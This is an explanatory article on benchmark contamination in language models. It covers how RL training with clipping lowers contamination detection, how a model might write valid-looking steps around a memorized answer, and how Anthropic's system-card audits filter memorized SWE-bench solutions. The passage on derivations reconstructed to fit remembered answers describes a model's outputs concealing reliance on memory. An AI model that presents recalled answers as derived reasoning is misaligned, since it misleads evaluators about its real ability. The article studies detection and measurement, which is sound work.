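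The experiments support this explanation. GRPO with clipping lowered detection by Loss from 75.48% to 61.26%, but GRPO without clipping lowered it only to 73.28%. A simpler method that trains on the model's correct responses, with no clipping, left detection at 77.51%. Adding clipping and a related correction to that method lowered detection to 57.58%, and removing only the clipping raised it to 74.39%. Further fine-tuning on clean problems didn't hide the contamination, so forgetting isn't a good explanation. The mathematical argument is less secure because it assumes that training includes both halves of the benchmark, while the main experiment used clean problems.

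At the second stage, contamination was hard to detect even without reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues took four models that could already reason at length and fine-tuned them on benchmark questions with written solutions. One, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses, improved from 59.83% to 69.24%. Most detectors did little better than guessing on these models. The fine-tuning had also made the models more confident on similar questions they hadn't seen, so the leaked ones didn't stand out.

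Part of that improvement may be real learning, because the leaked questions came with full solutions. The study also can't show much about reconstructed derivations, because the detectors measure how predictable a model's text is and don't check whether its steps are valid.

### Cleaner steps around a remembered answer

Reinforcement learning could make a reconstructed derivation harder to recognize in the following way:

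1. On problems whose answers the model doesn't know, sound steps earn the reward more often than faulty ones.
2. The model therefore gets better at writing sound steps, including on benchmark questions.
3. On a question whose answer it has memorized, it now writes sound steps that lead to that answer.
4. Nothing in this training removes the memory.

A response like number 2 in the table about Jack's books would turn into one like number 1. A reader who checked every line would find no errors, even if the model would still have answered 160 after a bad division. The model may instead have come to rely on the steps for its answer, and the only way to find out is to alter them and see whether the answer changes.

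The first premise depends on the rewards being correct. Random rewards are as likely to reinforce faulty steps as valid ones, and rewards for wrong answers may favor mistakes. Developers could reward valid steps as well as correct answers, which would stop response 2 from earning the full reward, but a memorized answer with valid steps would still earn it.

None of these studies measured this effect directly, because none graded the steps on memorized questions before and after training. Yan and colleagues tracked answers and activations, *Reasoning or Memorization?* compared the wording of responses, and Wang and colleagues measured response probabilities. To test for the effect, researchers could teach a model a set of answers without solutions, then train it with correct rewards on other problems. Before and after that training, they would grade the steps the model writes for the memorized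 questions and test whether planting an error in those steps changes the answer. If the steps improved but planted errors still made no difference, the model would be writing better derivations while still answering from memory.

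## How much of a benchmark score comes from memory

A model can memorize many of a benchmark's answers and still get almost none of its score from them. It helps to distinguish the share of items that leaked into the training data, the share whose answers the model can recall, and the number of points that recall adds to the score. All of the GSM8K training questions had leaked into Qwen2.5-Math's training data, and the model could recall the answers to perhaps 19% of them, but recall added about zero points when the model could write out its working.

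### From recalled answers to points

The formula for the drop on renumbered items also gives the points that memory adds to a score, because memory helps only on recalled items that the model would otherwise get wrong. If a model always recalls the correct answer to a share m of the items, would get a share a of the whole benchmark right without memory, and recalls easy and hard items equally often, then

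gain = m(1 − a).

When a model recalls 20% of a benchmark's answers (m = 0.2), memory adds 6 points to its score if it would solve 70% of the items without recall (a = 0.7). It adds only 1 point if the model would solve 95% (a = 0.95), because that model would have solved 95% of the recalled items anyway.

The formula assumes that a recalled answer is always correct and always appears in the response. This isn't quite true, since a model may use a memory on one run and not on the next. The formula also assumes that leaked items don't help the model with the rest of the benchmark.

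The assumption about difficulty matters most. Without it, the gain is m(1 − b), where b is the accuracy the model would have had on the recalled items without memorization. If it would have failed all of them, the gain is m. The table shows both cases for m = 0.2.

| Accuracy without memory | Gain if recall is spread evenly | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 points | 20 points |
| 70% | 6 points | 20 points |
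| 95% | 1 point | 5 points |

Memory can add little to a strong model's score, even in the worst case, because the model would fail few items without it. But a tester who sees only a final score of 95% can't tell whether the model solved 95% of the items or solved 75% and remembered the answers to another 20%.

### SWE-bench without the suspicious problems

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried to measure how much memory affected a real model's scores. The model, which Anthropic released only to selected partners, scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on three versions of SWE-bench. All three take their tasks from public code, so memory was an obvious possible cause.

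| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 points |

Anthropic had a Claude model, the auditor, compare each solution with the gold patch and estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that the solution came from memory. The auditor looked for signs such as identical code where other code would have worked, or matching distinctive comments. Anthropic instructed it to discount overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway. A separate rule flagged solutions that copied many of the gold patch's comments.

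Both checks covered every attempt by Mythos Preview and the older Claude models. If they flagged any attempt by any model, Anthropic removed that problem for all the models and recalculated their pass rates. It repeated this for every cutoff on the auditor's scale, because no single cutoff is obviously right.

At a cutoff of 0.7, the filter removed 8% to 15% of the problems in each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Mythos Preview still led by at least 9.6 points on Verified, 20.9 on Pro and 6 on Multilingual. It stayed well ahead at every other cutoff too, although the results were mostly noise once fewer than about 30 problems remained.

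Anthropic argues that memorization doesn't explain the improvement, because the lead remains after filtering and the model also improved on internal benchmarks that aren't in any training data. It first says that memorization is not "a primary explanation", and later drops the word "primary". The evidence better supports the first, weaker claim, since the lead shrank somewhat after filtering.

Both claims are about the lead, not the scores. If Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 had memorized the same fixes, both scores would be too high, but the difference between them could still be accurate. Anthropic later said that Claude Opus 4.7's lead over Opus 4.6 also held without the suspicious problems. ddxgz objects in *incomparable swe bench pro scores* that Anthropic still reported 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro without saying which problems it had flagged or what the score would be without them.

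### A simulated model that gains only from memory

A lead that survives a memorization filter can be misleading, depending on how the filter works. kmdupr33 simulated this problem in *anthropic-error*. The simulated Opus 4.6 solves about 400 of 500 problems, each with a random memorization score. The simulated Mythos solves the same 400 and about 50 more, so its 10-point lead comes entirely from those 50, which get higher memorization scores.

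The simulation then filters each model by its own scores. At a cutoff of 0.7, Opus still passes about 80% and Mythos about 89%, so the lead has hardly changed. Even a perfect filter, removing all 50 memorized problems, would leave Mythos with 400 out of 450, also 89%. The lead persists because the filter removes the hard problems from Mythos's total but not from Opus's.

This would be a serious flaw, but Anthropic's filter avoids it by removing a flagged problem for every model. If we apply that rule to the simulation, the lead at a cutoff of 0.7 falls from 10 points to about 4.5, and it keeps shrinking as the cutoff gets stricter, to about 1 point at 0.3. A perfect filter would leave both models with 400 out of 450 and no lead. Mythos Preview's real lead didn't disappear in this way, which is some evidence that the lead didn't come entirely from solutions the auditor could recognize.

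### Solutions the auditor could miss

A model can pass a SWE-bench task from memory without copying much code. On the Django task that needs the `edit_only` parameter, a model that remembers only the parameter's name can write everything else itself. The auditor would find one matching word in an otherwise original solution and might reasonably discount the match.

Much of Mythos Preview's 13-point lead over Opus 4.6 could come from tasks like this, where a correct solution may fail unless the programmer knows or guesses something extra. OpenAI's audit found serious faults in 82 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it reviewed. Mythos Preview failed only about 30 of the benchmark's 500 tasks per run, so it must have passed at least 51 of those 82, or about 10% of the benchmark. Opus 4.6 failed about 96 tasks, which could include all 82.

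A model could know the expected name from memory, but a better programmer might infer it from the conventions of the surrounding code. OpenAI's reviewers may also have been too strict about what counts as a fault. Nobody has published a breakdown of how Mythos Preview passed these tasks.

The filtered scores contain another hint of memorization. As the filter loosened and readmitted suspicious problems, the older models' pass rates fell, while Mythos Preview's stayed roughly level. The suspicious problems were evidently harder for the older models. Anthropic says this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the difficult ones. The pattern could also result from how the auditor selects problems. A working solution is more likely than a failed one to resemble the gold patch, so the auditor would tend to flag problems that Mythos Preview had solved, even if it had solved them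 without memorization.

In one flagged case, the model derived, built and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the gold patch at the end and reproduced the patch's exact helper functions. That problem would count toward m, even though memory may not have raised the score.

Memory could explain the whole lead on SWE-bench Verified only if the auditor missed more than 60% of the memorized problems behind it, at a setting Anthropic chose to catch as many as possible. The lead of 13.1 points is about 65 problems. After filtering at 0.7, the lead was still at least 9.6 points on at least 425 problems, so the auditor would have missed at least 41 of the 65.

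That is possible, since remembered details leave so little trace and Anthropic doesn't report how many known cases of memorization the auditor catches. Anthropic could measure this by training a model on the fixes for half the tasks and running the auditor on that model's solutions. The filter probably misses some of the solutions that matter most, but it is hard to believe that it misses enough to explain the whole lead, especially the 24 points on SWE-bench Pro.

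Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?*, an outside comparison, finds the model a month or two ahead of the trend on many high-quality benchmarks and about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro, a public coding test. Memory could explain the larger lead on SWE-bench Pro, but so could a particular strength in coding.

### Charts, textbook images and web searches

Anthropic used another method for CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in research papers. Anthropic filters out training images that match a benchmark's images, but the questions and answers can still appear as text. It searched its pretraining text for CharXiv items with distinctive answers and found most of those question-answer pairs. Researchers then rewrote 100 questions by hand so that the answers changed. A question about the second-highest line on a chart might become one about the second-lowest.

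Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the rewritten questions than on the originals. Anthropic concludes that contamination is unlikely to have contributed meaningfully to Mythos Preview's score. Leakage was widespread but brought little visible gain, possibly because a question about a chart is hard to link to its answer without the chart, and Anthropic had tried to remove the charts.

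The test could still miss a small gain. If a model solves 86% of the questions without memory and recalls 20% of the answers, memory adds 2.8 points, which is less than the standard error of about 3.5 points for a score on 100 questions at that accuracy. The rewritten questions also seem to have been slightly easier, since three models from different developers all did better on them, and that could hide a gain.

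Anthropic couldn't make such a comparison for MMMU-Pro, another test with images. It found a large fraction of the benchmark's images in the training data, mostly from textbooks, homework sites and document collections. Only a few questions had charts or figures that were easy to alter without changing the difficulty, and results on those alone would have been unrepresentative. Anthropic left the benchmark out of the card, which seems right, because it had no way to tell how much the leak affected the score.

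BrowseComp consists of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with search tools. To estimate how much the model had memorized, Anthropic turned off its tools and thinking, and it scored 24%. Some of those responses were long and narrowed down the possibilities step by step, so Anthropic looked only at responses of up to 5,000 tokens. Of these, 15.1% were correct, a figure Anthropic calls a better upper bound on memorization.

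If we take 15.1% as m and assume that recall is spread evenly, the accuracy without memory is (86.9 − 15.1)/(100 − 15.1) = 84.6%, and memory adds 2.3 points. If the model could have found none of the recalled answers by searching, memory adds the full 15.1 points. The 15.1% bound may be too high, because a model may know a fact from ordinary reading without having seen the question, or too low, because it may need to think for a while before it remembers an answer.

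### Leaked items can help with the rest of the test

All of these estimates assume that a leak helps only on the items that leaked. Spiesberger and colleagues found that it often helps on other items from the same benchmark too. They studied semantic duplicates, which are training examples that pose the same task as a test item, pose a more general version of it, or supply the key idea for solving it. These include reworded items as well as examples with different numbers or a different story.

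They first measured how common such duplicates are. They took all the data from the later stages of Olmo 3's training and 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total, and used a model to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each test item, they found the closest training texts and had Gemini models judge whether they were real duplicates.

Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate. This is unsurprising because the exercises are so basic. One asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which many people must have written without ever hearing of MBPP. Of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, 75.9% had at least one duplicate, and easier problems were more likely to have one.

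The researchers then split each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or duplicates of one half, with solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. MuSR tests reasoning about stories, and ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles. The table shows accuracy before and after fine-tuning, for one type of duplicate per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies, leaked half | Exact copies, other half | Duplicates, leaked half | Duplicates, other half |
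|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.1% | 53.6% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 39.2% | 36.2% |

On MuSR, the model gained about 20 points on both the leaked half and the other half, so it must have learned something about how to solve MuSR problems rather than recalling answers. With exact copies of MBPP, it gained 16.6 points on the leaked half and only 2.4 on the other, which looks much more like memorization. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because at least 49.5% of the test set was already in Olmo 3's training data.

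What Olmo 3 learned from MuSR didn't transfer to TrueDetective, a related test, although its scores there were close to chance throughout. Spiesberger and colleagues call this "shallow generalization". But training on duplicates of MBPP raised the score on HumanEval, a different coding test, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so gains can sometimes carry over to other tests. Training on texts that were merely similar to the test items produced no such gains.

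The researchers also tried a dose meant to be realistic. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of these replaced by duplicates, four for each leaked MuSR item. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models beat the clean ones by these margins:

| Model | Leaked half | Other half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 16.9 points | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
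| Qwen3 | 13.2 points | 9.9 points | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5 | 15.3 points | 11.4 points | 3.9 points |

The last column is a rough estimate of how much of the advantage came from having seen particular items. At least two thirds of the advantage also appeared on items that hadn't leaked, so the leak raised a as well as m in the formula.

The rate of four duplicates per 10,000 examples may be less realistic than it sounds, because it comes from MBPP, where duplicates are unusually common. The search found none for MuSR. Part of Olmo 3's advantage on the other half came from the clean model getting worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

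Still, the result exposes a weakness in any test that compares leaked items with the rest of the same benchmark. If training on some SWE-bench tasks made Mythos Preview better at all of them, Anthropic's filter would remove the suspicious tasks, but the scores on the remaining tasks would still include that improvement. Whether the improvement should count against a model depends on what the score is for. Practice on Django makes a programmer better at fixing Django but may not help with an unfamiliar project.

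### Contests held after the training data ends

The simplest way to rule out memorized answers is to use questions that didn't exist when the model's training data was collected. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) took place on March 21–22, after Mythos Preview's training cutoff. Its six problems require proofs, so even a recalled answer would earn little credit without a valid derivation.

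Anthropic followed the grading method of MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each proof, three models graded it, and the lowest grade counted. Mythos Preview scored 97.6% over ten attempts at each problem, compared with 42.3% for Opus 4.6. Two of the three graders were Anthropic models, but Gemini found no faults in 58 of the 60 proofs. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) reports a similar jump on the same contest, from 69.3 for the previous model to 96.7 for Claude Opus 4.8.

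Claude Opus 5's training data ends in May 2026, before the International Mathematical Olympiad on July 15–16. Anthropic had the model write four solutions to each of the six problems, and a panel of three models judged all 24 correct. Human experts then graded one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and gave all six full marks. The total of 42 out of 42 is well above the 29 needed for a gold medal.

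These results show that the models can solve very hard problems without having seen the answers. The article on Opus 4.8 says that the date rules out contamination, which is true of the USAMO problems themselves. Practice on older olympiads surely helped, but the contest is meant to test the use of remembered methods on new problems.

A model's score on new problems also limits how much memory can add to its score on older problems of equal difficulty. A model that gets 97.6% on new olympiad problems has at most 2.4 points to gain from memory on equally hard old ones. This limit doesn't show whether the model recalls the old answers. It might recognize every problem and write a derivation around each remembered answer, even if it could have solved them all without memory.

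Opus 5's perfect score on a 2026 contest doesn't show that Opus 4.5 scored 92.77% on the 2025 AIME without memorized answers, because they are different models. A model's lower score on a new contest suggests that it memorized answers to an old one only if the two contests are comparable. Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on the 2025 AIME and 42.3% on the 2026 USAMO, but the USAMO is the harder stage of the same competition and requires proofs, so most of that gap could exist without any contamination.

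A more informative test would give one model the same contest from two years, one before its training cutoff and one after. But the AIME has only 30 questions a year. For a model that solves about 90% of them, the difference between two years' scores has a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points, so only a large gain from memory would be detectable. Running each exam many times wouldn't solve this, because one year's questions may be easier for the model.

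### Newer tests in the Opus 5 card

By July 2026, Anthropic was relying more on new questions. The Opus 5 card includes results on the olympiad, on 49 research-level problems taken from June 2026 papers (90.8% without tools), and on DeepSWE, 113 programming tasks that its makers wrote from scratch to avoid contamination. The card has no contamination section like the one in the Mythos Preview card. It reports 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified without any check for memorization, but leaves that benchmark out of its summary table.

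Anthropic also changed its description of SWE-bench Pro. The Mythos Preview card said the benchmark had "no public ground-truth leakage", even though the same card reported signs of memorization on it. The Opus 5 card describes the leakage as "reduced".

Comparing SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE gives a rough check on what memory contributes:

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.2% | 68.8% |
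| Claude Fable 5 | 80% | 69.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 72.7% |

Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by 10 points on the public tasks and by almost as much on the new ones, so memory of public fixes probably doesn't explain the improvement. However, Opus 5 leads OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 14.6 points on SWE-bench Pro and trails it by 3.9 on DeepSWE, as we would expect if the Claude models had memorized more of SWE-bench Pro. The two tests may also reward different skills, and Anthropic took the GPT-5.6 Sol figures from other published results, so the models may not have been tested under the same conditions.
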